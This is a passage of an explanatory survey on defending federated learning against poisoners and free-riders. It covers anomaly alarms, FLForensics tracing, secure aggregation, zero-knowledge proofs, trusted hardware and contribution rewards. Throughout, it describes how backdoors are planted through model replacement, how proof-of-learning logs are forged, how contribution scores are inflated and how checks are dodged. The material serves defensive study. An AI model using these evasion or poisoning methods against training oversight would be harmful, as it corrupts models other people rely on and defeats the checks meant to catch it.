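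The alarm is less likely to detect subtle attacks, because it compares whole models instead of updates. A local model is the global model plus an update, which is usually small. If the update is a tenth as long as the global model and at right angles to it, the similarity is still 0.995. An update at right angles would have to be 1.7 times as long as the global model to lower the similarity to 0.5. A free-rider that returns the global model unchanged has a similarity of 1, the highest possible.

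### Why three standard deviations became a half

Han and colleagues call the second stage the "3σ rule", after the common practice of treating values more than three standard deviations from the mean as outliers. But they set λ to 0.5 by default because that worked best in their tests.

A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean could not have flagged any of ten clients, because no client in a group that size can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. An extreme value raises both the mean and the standard deviation it is measured against. If four clients are equally far out and the other six are close to zero, the four are only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

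A low λ is safe only if the alarm is correct. During a strong attack, the malicious models raise the standard deviation enough to keep honest clients below the cut-off. After a false alarm, there are no malicious models to raise it. If honest clients' distances follow a bell curve, the server would remove the roughly 31% of them that lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. With λ at 3, it would remove about 0.1%.

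More clients also mean more false alarms, since a single low similarity sets off the alarm. If each honest client had a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, a federation of ten would have one or more in 1% of rounds, and the example federation in 63% of rounds. Each time, the server would remove about 310 honest clients, starting with those whose data is most unusual. Han and colleagues tested at most 100 clients.

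Their system also lets clients check that the server ran the detection. The server produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Producing the proof took between 33 and 100 seconds, depending on the model, and checking it took three milliseconds. The proof does not show whether the clients trained.

### Finding the culprits afterwards

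The most selective option is to audit nobody until the finished model makes an error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) introduces FLForensics, which investigates a targeted attack after someone finds an input that the model gets wrong.

During training, the server saves the global model and all the updates every ten rounds. Suppose users later find that the model labels a car with a certain sticker as a bird. For each client *k*, the server calculates how much its saved updates pushed the model towards that answer:

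$$s_k = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot \Delta_k^t$$

Here *x* is the photo of the car, *y* is the wrong label "bird", $\ell$ is the model's error if "bird" were the right answer, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of that error, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size. A client whose updates made the model more likely to answer "bird" gets a positive score.

An honest client with a lot of bird photos can also get a high score, because its training makes the model more likely to label any image "bird". The server therefore calculates a second score with a random image in place of the car. The honest client scores high on both images, while the attacker scores high mainly on the car. FLForensics groups clients with similar pairs of scores and picks out the groups that pushed the model towards "bird" on the car but comparatively little on the random image.

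The researchers tested three attacks on five datasets, mostly with 100 clients, of which 20% were malicious. FLForensics classified at least 95% of clients correctly in all 15 combinations. It wrongly accused at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. If it had used only the score for the car, it would have accused at least 10% of honest clients in most cases.

FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent updates during training, did far worse in the same tests. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, it flagged all the honest clients and none of the malicious ones on all three standard image datasets.

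### What tracing needs

Saving 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients took 15.2 GB for a small image model. In the example federation, saving all 500 rounds would take 20 TB, while saving every tenth round would take 2 TB. The calculations for the whole investigation would take about a trillion multiplications, which is less than testing every client's model on 2,000 examples in a single round.

FLForensics becomes less reliable when attackers poison only some rounds, but the attack usually becomes weaker too. These are results for small colour photographs:

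| When the malicious clients attack | Attack success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Every fifth round | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every tenth round | 11.6% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Half of rounds, at random | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
| A fifth of rounds, at random | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* concludes that anything attackers do to avoid FLForensics also makes their attack less effective. This doesn't follow for model replacement, which can work in a single round. If the server saves every tenth round, it has a 90% chance of missing the round with the attack. The paper's tests don't include a single-round attack.

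Phones are hard to audit for the same reason. A phone that takes part in two rounds has only a 19% chance of appearing in any of the saved rounds. When the researchers tested a federation in which only some clients took part in each round, they saved every round.

After finding the culprits, the server still has to undo the damage. In one test, retraining without the accused clients reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%. But the federation had to train the model a second time, and by then users had already been relying on the poisoned one.

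Tracing a wrong answer back to the client whose update caused it can strengthen deterrence, because a poisoner that escapes a 5% random audit may still face a penalty months later. This only works if the server can still find the client, which is unlikely if the attacker used throwaway accounts. Tracing also doesn't deter free-riders, because their updates don't cause any particular wrong answer for the server to trace.

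The server keeps the updates in case it has to investigate, and they are also a privacy risk for as long as it does. Under ordinary secure aggregation, the server would have no individual updates to trace.

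## Can cryptography or secure hardware replace the auditor?

Most audits and detectors require access to each client's update, which secure aggregation deliberately prevents. Cryptography can let each client prove that its hidden update follows an agreed rule, while the server learns only the sum of the updates. Alternatively, secure hardware in the client's machine can sign a statement identifying the program that produced the update.

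### How the masks cancel

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 5, 7 and 9 for a single parameter and want to add them up without revealing them. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. The lower-numbered client adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. Results wrap round at 100, so 115 becomes 15.

| Client | Update | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 30 + 80 | 15 |
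| 2 | 7 | − 30 + 45 | 22 |
| 3 | 9 | − 80 − 45 | 84 |

The uploads add up to 121, which wraps round to 21, the correct total. The server learns nothing from a single upload, because that upload could be any number from 0 to 99 whatever the update was.

A real model needs a mask for each of its parameters. *Armadillo* (2025) gives client *i*'s mask in a widely used version of the protocol as

$$r_i = \sum_{j > i} \text{PRG}(p_{ij}) - \sum_{j < i} \text{PRG}(p_{ij}) + \text{PRG}(z_i)$$

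Here $p_{ij}$ is a short secret that clients *i* and *j* share, and PRG is a generator that stretches it into millions of random-looking numbers. Each client pairs with only a few others, and the number of partners grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. If a client drops out, the remaining clients help the server reconstruct the masks that no longer cancel. The extra secret $z_i$ protects a client whose upload arrives after the server has reconstructed its masks.

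The masks add very little overhead. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) found that setting them up among 100 clients took about 9 KB of traffic and 24 milliseconds of computation per client per round. The masks protect less in a small federation. With three members, any two can subtract their own updates from the total and read the third's.

### What a single update gives away

Consider a simple model that predicts a patient's risk by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding a constant. If a client trains for one step on one patient, with learning rate $\lambda$ and error signal *e*, the weights *w* and the constant *b* change by

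$$\Delta w = -\lambda e x, \qquad \Delta b = -\lambda e$$

where *x* is the list of the patient's measurements. The server can divide the first by the second and get *x*. For example, if the weights change by −0.6 and −0.2 and the constant by −0.2, the measurements were 3 and 1.

After 60 steps on 600 examples, the contributions of different patients mix, so simple division no longer works. But the server can still search for data that would produce a similar update. Lycklama and colleagues cite several attacks that reconstruct sensitive data from clients' gradients.

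Even the combined models can leak training data. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the combined models from a federation of organisations to recover individual training examples and identify which of them came from the same client. The attack works only on models whose first layer connects every input to every unit.

### What the server loses

A server that receives the masked values 15, 22 and 84 can't test the three local models, compare them, take their median or scale down the largest update. Group testing avoids this problem by checking sums of several clients' updates, but it gives each client less privacy because its update is hidden among fewer others.

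Masking also gives clients a new way to cheat. If client 2 subtracts 31 instead of 30, the total comes to 20, and the server can't detect the error. According to Lycklama and colleagues, the original protocol guaranteed privacy but not a correct total. In their own system, RoFL, the server can detect inconsistent masks, and it then abandons the round and starts again with other clients.

### Proving something about a hidden number

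A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing anything else about the value. It usually starts with a commitment, which fixes the value without disclosing it, like a sealed envelope. A common form is

$$C = g^x h^r$$

where *x* is the hidden value, *r* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are public. If the server multiplies two commitments, the exponents add up, so it gets a commitment to the sum of the two values. It can therefore check the total without opening any single envelope.

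A toy example shows how a client can prove that it knows a hidden number. The example leaves out *h*, sets *g* to 2, and keeps only remainders after division by 23. The client's secret is 5, so the client publishes 9, the remainder of 2⁵ = 32.

1. The client picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The server replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The client multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 5 + 4 = 19. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends 8.
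4. The server checks that 2⁸ and 16 × 9³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 3.

The random 4 hides the 5 from the server. A client that doesn't know the secret can prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but real systems use such huge numbers that the server will almost certainly pick a different challenge.

Longer proofs combine many steps of this kind. For instance, a client can show that a committed number consists of eight binary digits and so lies between 0 and 255. The random factor $h^r$ matters because a parameter's change is a small number, which the server could otherwise find by trying every possibility.

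### Four systems for hidden updates

The four best-known systems mainly prove that an update is well formed, which usually means within a size limit:

- **RoFL** can limit each parameter separately or the length of the whole update. For the length, the client also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit.
- **EIFFeL** can enforce any rule. According to *EIFFeL* (2021), it also removes malformed updates from the total. Each client splits its update into pieces that mean nothing alone and sends them to the other clients, who check them together.
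- **ACORN**, by Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), limits the length with a theorem from 1770, which says that every whole number from zero upwards is a sum of four squares. If the squared limit is 30 and the squared length is 23, the client shows that the difference is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. An update over the limit would leave a negative difference, which no four squares can match.
- **RiseFL** estimates the length. After the clients have committed to their updates, the server draws 1,000 random directions. Each client proves how far its update extends in those directions overall, and the average of the squares reveals the length to within a few per cent.

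RiseFL comes from Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. They compared all four with 100 clients, a model of 100,000 parameters and one processor thread on each side:

| System | Time per client | Server time | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12.5 GB |
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
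| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

In EIFFeL, the clients do almost all the checking. Each client's work grows in proportion to the number of clients times the number of cheating clients the system must tolerate, so doubling both quadruples it. In the other three systems, a client's work hardly depends on how many others take part, while the server's checking grows in proportion to the number of clients.

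The table's absolute times are probably too high for the older systems. Bell and colleagues report under 80 seconds per client for ACORN with 250,000 parameters, more than eight times faster per parameter than in the table. Lycklama and colleagues report 157 seconds for RoFL with 262,000 parameters on a machine with 16 virtual processors, also about eight times faster. *EIFFeL* reports 2.4 seconds per round for training a digit recogniser with 100 clients. Zhu, Wu and colleagues ran the tests in the table on a laptop processor, and had to write their own version of EIFFeL because its code wasn't public.

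Only RiseFL could handle a million parameters on that machine. The other three ran out of memory at 16 GB. RiseFL took 79 seconds per client and 22 minutes on the server, with 31 MB of traffic per client.

If those figures scale in proportion to the example federation's 10 million parameters and 1,000 clients, each client would need about 13 minutes of computation and 310 MB of traffic per round. The server would need about 21 hours on one thread, or about 12 minutes if it split the work across 100 threads. That is feasible for hospitals, but a phone would have to upload nearly eight times as much as without the proof.

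### Checking only part of the update

Lycklama and colleagues reduce the work in RoFL by checking only a random sample of the parameters. The server chooses the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, so a cheating client can't adjust the parameters that will be checked. If at least 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 of them has a one in 100 million chance of missing the violation. For 262,000 parameters, sampling cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds and the server's time per client from 19 to 3 seconds.

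The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the model, but the 0.5% is an assumption about the attacker. In the example federation, an attacker could exceed the limit by any amount on just 100 of the 10 million parameters, and the server would catch this less than 4% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge the gap but think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated.

The traffic falls much less, because the client still has to commit to every parameter. An update with 262,000 parameters grows from about 1 MB to 51 MB, or 75 MB if the limit applies to the update's total length. At the same rate, each client in the example federation would upload 2 to 3 GB per round.

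The cryptography adds proportionally less time when training itself is slow. For a text model trained on Shakespeare, a round took 881 seconds with secure aggregation alone and 1,114 seconds with random checks. For an image network with a third as many parameters, the same checks lengthened a round from 21 seconds to 131.

RiseFL's estimate lets some updates over the limit pass. With 1,000 random directions, an update 20% over the limit will very probably pass, but one 40% over will almost certainly fail. Zhu, Wu and colleagues calculate that an attacker can expect to do at most 24% more damage than under an exact limit, or 8% more if the server uses 9,000 directions.

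### What a size limit stops

A limit on the length of each update is well suited to stopping model replacement, which depends on a greatly enlarged update. Lycklama and colleagues simulated a single attacker among 30 or 40 clients in one round. Without a limit, the attacker could plant a backdoor immediately by multiplying its update by 30 on handwritten digits or by 100 on small colour photographs. All three adaptive attacks they tried failed when the limit was in place.

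An attacker that took part in every round did better, depending on how common the inputs it targeted were. When they were common, as when the attacker wanted the model to read ordinary 7s as 1s, the backdoor worked less than 10% of the time throughout training. When they were rare, the limit only slowed the attack. The model read European-style 7s as 1s half the time after 75 rounds, and labeled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks half the time after 500 rounds.

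The limit in these tests was 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. Clients can report these lengths without proof, because the median stays reliable as long as most clients tell the truth.

With the limit in place, model poisoning had little advantage over training on mislabelled data. Lycklama and colleagues see this as a success because it takes away the attacker's extra power. It also means that a participant can still poison the model by following the protocol exactly but training on bad data.

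A limit on update length, like clipping, lets through free-riders and the poisoner that shifts every parameter by half a standard deviation, because their updates aren't unusually long. The server could also require a minimum length, but a free-rider could meet it by adding noise.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues explain how RiseFL could enforce a stricter rule, requiring each update to point in roughly the same direction as one that the server publishes. Like FLTrust, this rule would exclude pure noise but not an early replay of the last global change.

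*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) has clients prove the accuracy of their models without revealing them. A free-rider can still pass this model audit by returning the broadcast model.

### A log of the training

To catch free-riders, the server needs proof that the agreed training took place. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way to provide it without heavy cryptography. The trainer saves intermediate models and the examples used to get from each to the next, and the auditor repeats some of the training steps. They argued that forging this record would take as much computation as training, because it is hard to work backwards from a finished model to the steps that produced it.

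Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found an easier way to forge a training log. A forger can invent a series of intermediate models that leads to the finished one, without finding the real steps. It then slightly alters a training example until a training step on it moves one invented model to the next. When the auditor repeats the step, it gets the expected result. Forging the log took significantly less computation than producing a real one.

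*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) went further. All seven researchers behind the original proposal wrote this paper with one other person. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) has the more modest goal of making forgery unprofitable, and assumes that cheats want to make money.

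This weakness is a problem for federated learning because a free-rider already has the starting model, which the server broadcast, and can fake a plausible finished one from past broadcasts. It only needs to fill in the training steps between them. An honest client, meanwhile, has to show the auditor its data.

### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every calculation and keeps the data hidden. The client commits to its dataset and its model, then proves that running the agreed algorithm on that dataset produces that model. This is much harder than proving that a model gave a certain answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex than inference.

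*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes much of the overhead to a mismatch with AI hardware. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying short, approximate numbers, but these proofs need exact arithmetic, often on 256-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result, which takes about 2.9 TB of memory in total for one fine-tuning step of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The work fits on an 80 GB processor only because the system goes through the model layer by layer.

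*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that can prove the training of an image network with 10 million parameters, as many as in the example federation. Each training step takes 15 minutes to prove. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes the server 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covers.

A client in the example federation would need about 15 hours to prove its 60 steps, and probably longer, because Kaizen's figure is for batches of 16 examples and the client's batches have 50. The server could check the proofs of all 1,000 clients in just over two minutes, whereas repeating their training would take 3 million training passes. Using proofs would remove almost all of the auditor's work but add about 15,000 hours of client computing per round.

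Other systems are faster or handle larger models:

| System | Model | Proving one step | Proving 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes | 15 hours |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second | Under 1 minute |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | 2 to 4 hours |

The figure for zkDL comes from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). It is hard to compare with Kaizen's because zkDL runs on a graphics processor, and because Kaizen's image network reuses its parameters many times per picture and so needs far more arithmetic at each step. If zkDL's speed carried over to the models that federations train, proofs of training would be practical for hospitals.

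*VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a common way to fine-tune language models, in which the original parameters stay fixed and training changes only a small added set. According to Xia and colleagues, the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself on one data-centre processor. The largest model in their list of proofs of training steps has 13 billion parameters. Another fine-tuning system in the list takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, and checking its proof takes under 0.2 seconds.

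Checking a proof isn't always much faster than repeating the training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* also gives figures for VeriML, an earlier system, on a small digit-recognition network. Training took 1.5 seconds, proving took 16.7 seconds, and checking took 1.2 seconds. An auditor allowed to see the data could have repeated the training in little more time than it took to check the proof.

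### Proving less than the whole training

A client could commit to all 60 intermediate models and prove only the steps the server picks afterwards. Xia and colleagues list this approach among the open problems. With Kaizen, proving six steps would take 1.5 hours, compared with 15 hours for all 60.

This would catch a free-rider that made up every step. But a poisoner needs only one false step, in which it replaces the model with whatever it likes. If the server picks six steps out of 60, it has a 10% chance of picking the false one.

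*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the training steps out of the proof. The trainer commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. The commitment comes first because a trainer that knew the texts beforehand could prepare the model for them. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

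What Liang and colleagues call a proof of training shows only that the model performs well on the test, so a free-rider that returned the global model would pass. The auditor can also ask for proof that the model has improved on an earlier version. That is a better test for free-riding, but a free-rider that replayed the last global change might sometimes pass it too.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a complete proof of every training step leaves room for manipulation, because the trainer can choose the random numbers used in training. Its method instead has the trainer prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the data the trainer committed to. This works only for problems that convex optimisation can solve to the optimum, which excludes neural networks. It also fits federated averaging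 poorly, because an honest client stops after a few passes and may still be far from the best model for its own data.

### Hardware that vouches for the program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. If it works as designed, even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. A federation could use it like this:

1. The client loads the agreed training program into the protected area.
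2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program.
4. The program trains on the client's data and signs the resulting model before it leaves the protected area, so the client can't swap it for another.

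A free-rider that skipped training would have no signed model to send, and neither would a poisoner that altered its model afterwards. The signing program could also mask the update, which would make the check compatible with secure aggregation.

TEEs are much faster than cryptographic proofs. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that trains on ordinary hardware, saves commitments to intermediate results, and later repeats randomly chosen parts inside a TEE. The system made training 11% to 36% slower, so one minute of training would take at most 82 seconds, compared with nearly 17 hours for a proof that takes 1,000 times as long. Storage is the larger burden. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the system keeps 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples. A hospital that made five passes over 600 examples would have to store roughly 260 to 450 GB per round.

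The disadvantage is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. In 2025, one team attached a probe to a server's memory and recovered the key that its Intel processor uses to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a fingerprint for a program that never ran.

Attacks of this kind require physical access, which is hard to get in a guarded data center. But a client that wants to free-ride owns the machine and can take as long as it likes. Trusted hardware is therefore weakest on clients' own machines, where a federation most needs it. The attack may still take too much effort for someone who only wants to save a few hours of computing, but not for a well-funded poisoner or a company that wants a valuable model.

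The server can use the same hardware, as Google's newer system does. A cheating client then has no physical access to it. A TEE on the server could also read each update, run a model audit and release only the total, so no person would see an individual update. Clients would have to trust the operator not to tamper with its own machines, and the audit would be no more accurate than outside the TEE.

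### Correct training on the wrong data

Neither a perfect proof nor an unbreakable chip shows that the training data is genuine. A client can download, buy or generate a dataset, train on it exactly as agreed, and send a valid proof, yet contribute nothing the others couldn't have got themselves. A poisoner can swap the labels before training, and the proof will still be valid. Tan and colleagues note that biased input gives a biased model even if the training was correct.

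*Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) treats fake and low-quality data as a separate problem and proposes that clients commit to their data before they train. This stops a client from changing its dataset later or claiming that the same model was trained on different data. But the commitment doesn't prove that the data is real, so a client can still commit to records of 600 invented patients.

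Someone outside the federation has to vouch for the records. A laboratory could sign each of its test results, or a bank could publish a commitment to its genuine transactions. The client would prove that every example it used carries a valid signature or appears in the bank's set, without revealing which ones. The proof would also have to rule out repeats, or a client could train on a single signed record 600 times.

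This could work for blood tests and payments, because a third party creates the record. It is much harder for keyboard data, because the phone that supplies the data is also the only device that records what somebody typed.

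## Do rewards tied to contribution stop free-riding?

A hospital that trains correctly on 600 invented patients can produce a valid proof of training, but its update probably won't help diagnose real patients. Instead of checking how clients made their updates, the server could reward them for how much those updates improve the model. Useful clients would get more money or a better model. Free-riders would get little or nothing, so the server wouldn't need the heavy penalties that random audits rely on.

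This works only if the server can measure each client's contribution and clients can't fake it.

### Sharing the credit between three hospitals

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model together. A and B treat similar patients with common diseases, and C treats rare ones. The table shows how far each group's model would beat guessing:

| Hospitals | Accuracy gained, in points |
|---|---|
| A alone, B alone, or A and B | 60 |
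| C alone | 20 |
| A and C, or B and C | 80 |
| All three | 80 |

A client's leave-one-out value is the amount the federation would lose without it. For C, that is 80 − 60 = 20 points. For A and B it is zero, because each can replace the other. Together the hospitals gained 80 points, but their leave-one-out values add up to only 20.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides up the whole gain. It assumes that clients join one at a time in a random order, and credits each with the average improvement it brings on joining:

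$$\phi_k = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *v*(*S*) is the gain of a group *S*, and the sum runs over every group that doesn't include client *k*. C adds 20 points whenever it joins. A adds 60 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its value is 30, as is B's. The three values add up to 80.

A free-rider can still earn a reward by copying, even though a client that never improves any group gets zero. If B has no patients and just copies A's update, B gets 30, half of the 60 A would have earned without B. A could also register a second time under another name. Three identical clients would get 20 each, so A would collect 40 instead of 30.

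### The cost of the audit comes back

Leave-one-out tests the model once with every client's update and once without each client's. In the example federation, the server would average the updates and test the result 1,001 times per round. With 2,000 test examples, that takes about 2 million forward passes, the same as testing every local model. A stricter version repeats the entire training without each client, which takes 1,001 training runs, including the one with every client.

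Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every possible group of clients. Twenty clients, one fiftieth of a 1,000-client federation, can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups, counting the empty one, and each extra client doubles the number. Testing all the groups of 20 clients on 2,000 examples would take about 2 billion forward passes per round.

A server can estimate the values by adding the clients one by one in several random orders and averaging the improvement each client makes. With 20 clients, 200 orders take about 4,000 tests. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. Hospital A's improvement is either 0 or 60, so its estimate is typically off by 3 points after 100 orders and by 1.5 after 400. The server can also stop partway through an order once the model is about as good as the one that includes every client.

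Sampling helps less with 1,000 clients. A hundred orders would take 100,000 tests per round. If the whole federation gains 80 points over the training run, the average client contributes only 0.08 points, which is less than two answers on a 2,000-question test. The server also needs test data and access to individual updates, as it does for an ordinary model audit.

### Worse models for worse clients

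S2-WEF leaves a free-rider's upload out of the average but still sends the free-rider the global model. Some reward schemes instead give low-scoring clients a worse model, for example by sending them only some of the latest parameter changes.

Nakamura describes two schemes that tie rewards to contribution. CFFL measures contributions on test data that the server holds, then gives clients models of different quality. RFFL needs no test data because it scores clients by the similarity of their updates. Nakamura cites results from Chen and colleagues in which RFFL fails against free-riders that replay the last global change. This makes sense because the replayed change is close to the average update. Nakamura also lists both schemes as unable to detect dynamic free-riders.

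Handing out different models has a cost for honest training too, because clients no longer start each round from the same parameters.

### Scoring updates by their variety

A server without test data can also look at how varied an update is. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, take the update to the model's last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. If *M* is that update, the server calculates

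$$\rho = \frac{MM^\top}{\operatorname{Tr}(MM^\top)}, \qquad S = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where the $p_j$ are the eigenvalues of *ρ*. They add up to one and show how the update divides its strength between independent directions. Late in training, these directions roughly correspond to the classes. An update that is equally strong in ten directions has an entropy *S* of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, while one that uses only two has ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Clients with more kinds of examples therefore tend to score higher.

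The simpler version of the method, SpectralFed, uses this entropy as the client's weight in the average. SpectralFuse adds a second score, the agreement between the client's update and the global one for each class, and gives more weight to whichever score ranks the clients more consistently from round to round. A consistent score can still be wrong, and in one run that Ukaye and colleagues analyse, SpectralFuse came to give more weight to the less accurate score. With five or six clients, the calculations and the averaging together took the server only 53 to 378 milliseconds per round.

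To test free-rider detection, the researchers trained five clients on small colour photographs for 200 rounds. One client, the free-rider, had only a few examples and duplicated them until its dataset was average in size. The researchers ran the test five times and flagged clients whose scores were far from the median. Both versions detected the free-rider with high accuracy in the middle and later rounds, but in the early rounds they missed it more often and sometimes flagged honest clients.

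The free-rider in this test did train, and the test doesn't include the usual fake updates. Ukaye and colleagues say that a simple check of the update's length would expose a client that doesn't train at all. But a client that sends random noise can scale it to any length.

Noise would also score very high on entropy, because it is about equally strong in every direction. If the last layer has ten classes and 512 weights for each, pure noise scores about 2.29 out of a possible 2.30. SpectralFed would probably give a free-rider who submits noise more weight than most honest clients. The second score in SpectralFuse should reduce the problem, since noise doesn't align with the global update. A free-rider who replays the last global change would probably do well on both scores.

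### Small and unusual clients

Ukaye and colleagues warn that scores based on similarity may penalise useful updates that differ from the rest. Scores based on entropy avoid this but are biased against clients whose data covers few classes. A clinic that holds data on only one rare disease would get a low score even if no other client had any cases of it.

Their measure of success doesn't reveal this bias, because it compares each client's score with the accuracy of a model trained on that client's data alone. For SpectralFuse, the average correlation was between 0.74 and 0.97 on photographs that the researchers divided unevenly among clients, and 0.40 on handwriting divided by writer. But hospital C's own model gains only 20 points, against 60 for A's, so a score that matched this measure perfectly would give C a third of A's weight, although C is the only hospital that the others can't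 replace.

C does better under Shapley values, but its score depends on the test set. If rare diseases make up 1% of the test cases, C can earn at most about 1% of the total credit for its contribution on them.

A scheme like CFFL would give a worse model to honest clinics that contribute little because they have little data. These clinics most need help from a federation, and their patients would bear the consequences. Rewarding contributions with money is fairer because every member can still receive the full model.

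Clients can also manipulate their contribution scores directly. *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack in which a client with poor data alters its local model so that the server overestimates its contribution. The attack worked against five methods of measuring contributions, and none of the six countermeasures tested was adequate. It is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce the global model's accuracy. If the federation divides a fixed sum according to contribution, the honest clients receive less money as a result.

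### Would clients contribute more data?

If contributions can be measured perfectly, a reward scheme can provably increase them. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) began with the case where every client gets the full model regardless of what it contributes. They assumed that all examples come from the same source, that each client pays a fixed cost per example, and that each additional example improves the model less than the one before. In equilibrium, where no client would gain by changing its own contribution, only the client with the lowest cost contributes anything.

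For example, suppose a model trained on *M* examples is worth

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 \times \left(1 - \frac{10}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

to each of two hospitals. An example costs the first hospital $5 to collect and the second $40. Working alone, the first would collect 10,000 examples and the second 2,500. If they share a model, the first still collects 10,000, but the second collects none, because its first example would cost $40 and add only $5 to the model's value. The federation ends up with fewer examples than the two hospitals would have collected separately.

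The proposed remedy is to withhold part of the model. If the second hospital contributes 2,500 examples, it gets a model worth as much as the one it could have trained alone. Each further example raises the value of its model by slightly more than $40, until it receives the full model. If the first hospital still contributes 10,000 examples, the second now contributes about 5,500, and no money changes hands.

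In the basic version, the server must know each client's costs and be able to count its genuine examples. A free-rider lies about how many genuine examples it has, so the server still needs an audit.

### Paying strangers to train a language model

Training projects on the open internet have tried tying real payments to contribution. They run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) put Bittensor's market value at about $2.12 billion, so participants have a strong financial incentive to cheat.

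Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the reward system that their own project, Templar, used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register without approval or identification. A computer called a validator scores the updates by how much each one reduces the model's error *L* on a random sample *D* of the training text:

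$$\text{score}_k = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t + \beta \Delta_k, D)$$

The small factor *β* limits the step, because one client's update is noisier than the average.

Testing every client like this would take too long, so the validator tests five randomly chosen clients per round. It ranks the five and updates their long-term ratings, much as a gaming site rates players after a match. The 15 clients with the best overall scores then get equal weight in the average.

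The validator also tells each client which text to train on. When it tests a client, it compares the improvement on that text with the improvement on other text. An honest client should usually do better on its assigned text, while a client that copied another's update should do about equally well on both. Over time, the copier's score falls towards zero. But the payment formula first subtracts the lowest score in the network from every score, so a copier with a score of zero still earns something whenever another client's score is negative.

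More clients go through quick checks that their model is up to date and that their update arrived on time and in the right format. Each failed check cuts the client's score by 25%. Payments rise with the square of the score, which discourages clients from splitting into several identities. If the lowest score is zero, one client with a score of 10 earns as much as 100 clients with a score of 1 combined.

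Lidin and colleagues report that the finished model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally. They can only estimate how much text their clients processed, at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

### How the paid clients cheated

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an unsigned guide to the project, describes some clients that copied other clients' updates and others that did good work until they had a high score, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards. The latter were dynamic free-riders in a live system, and long-term ratings gave them a reason to do this.

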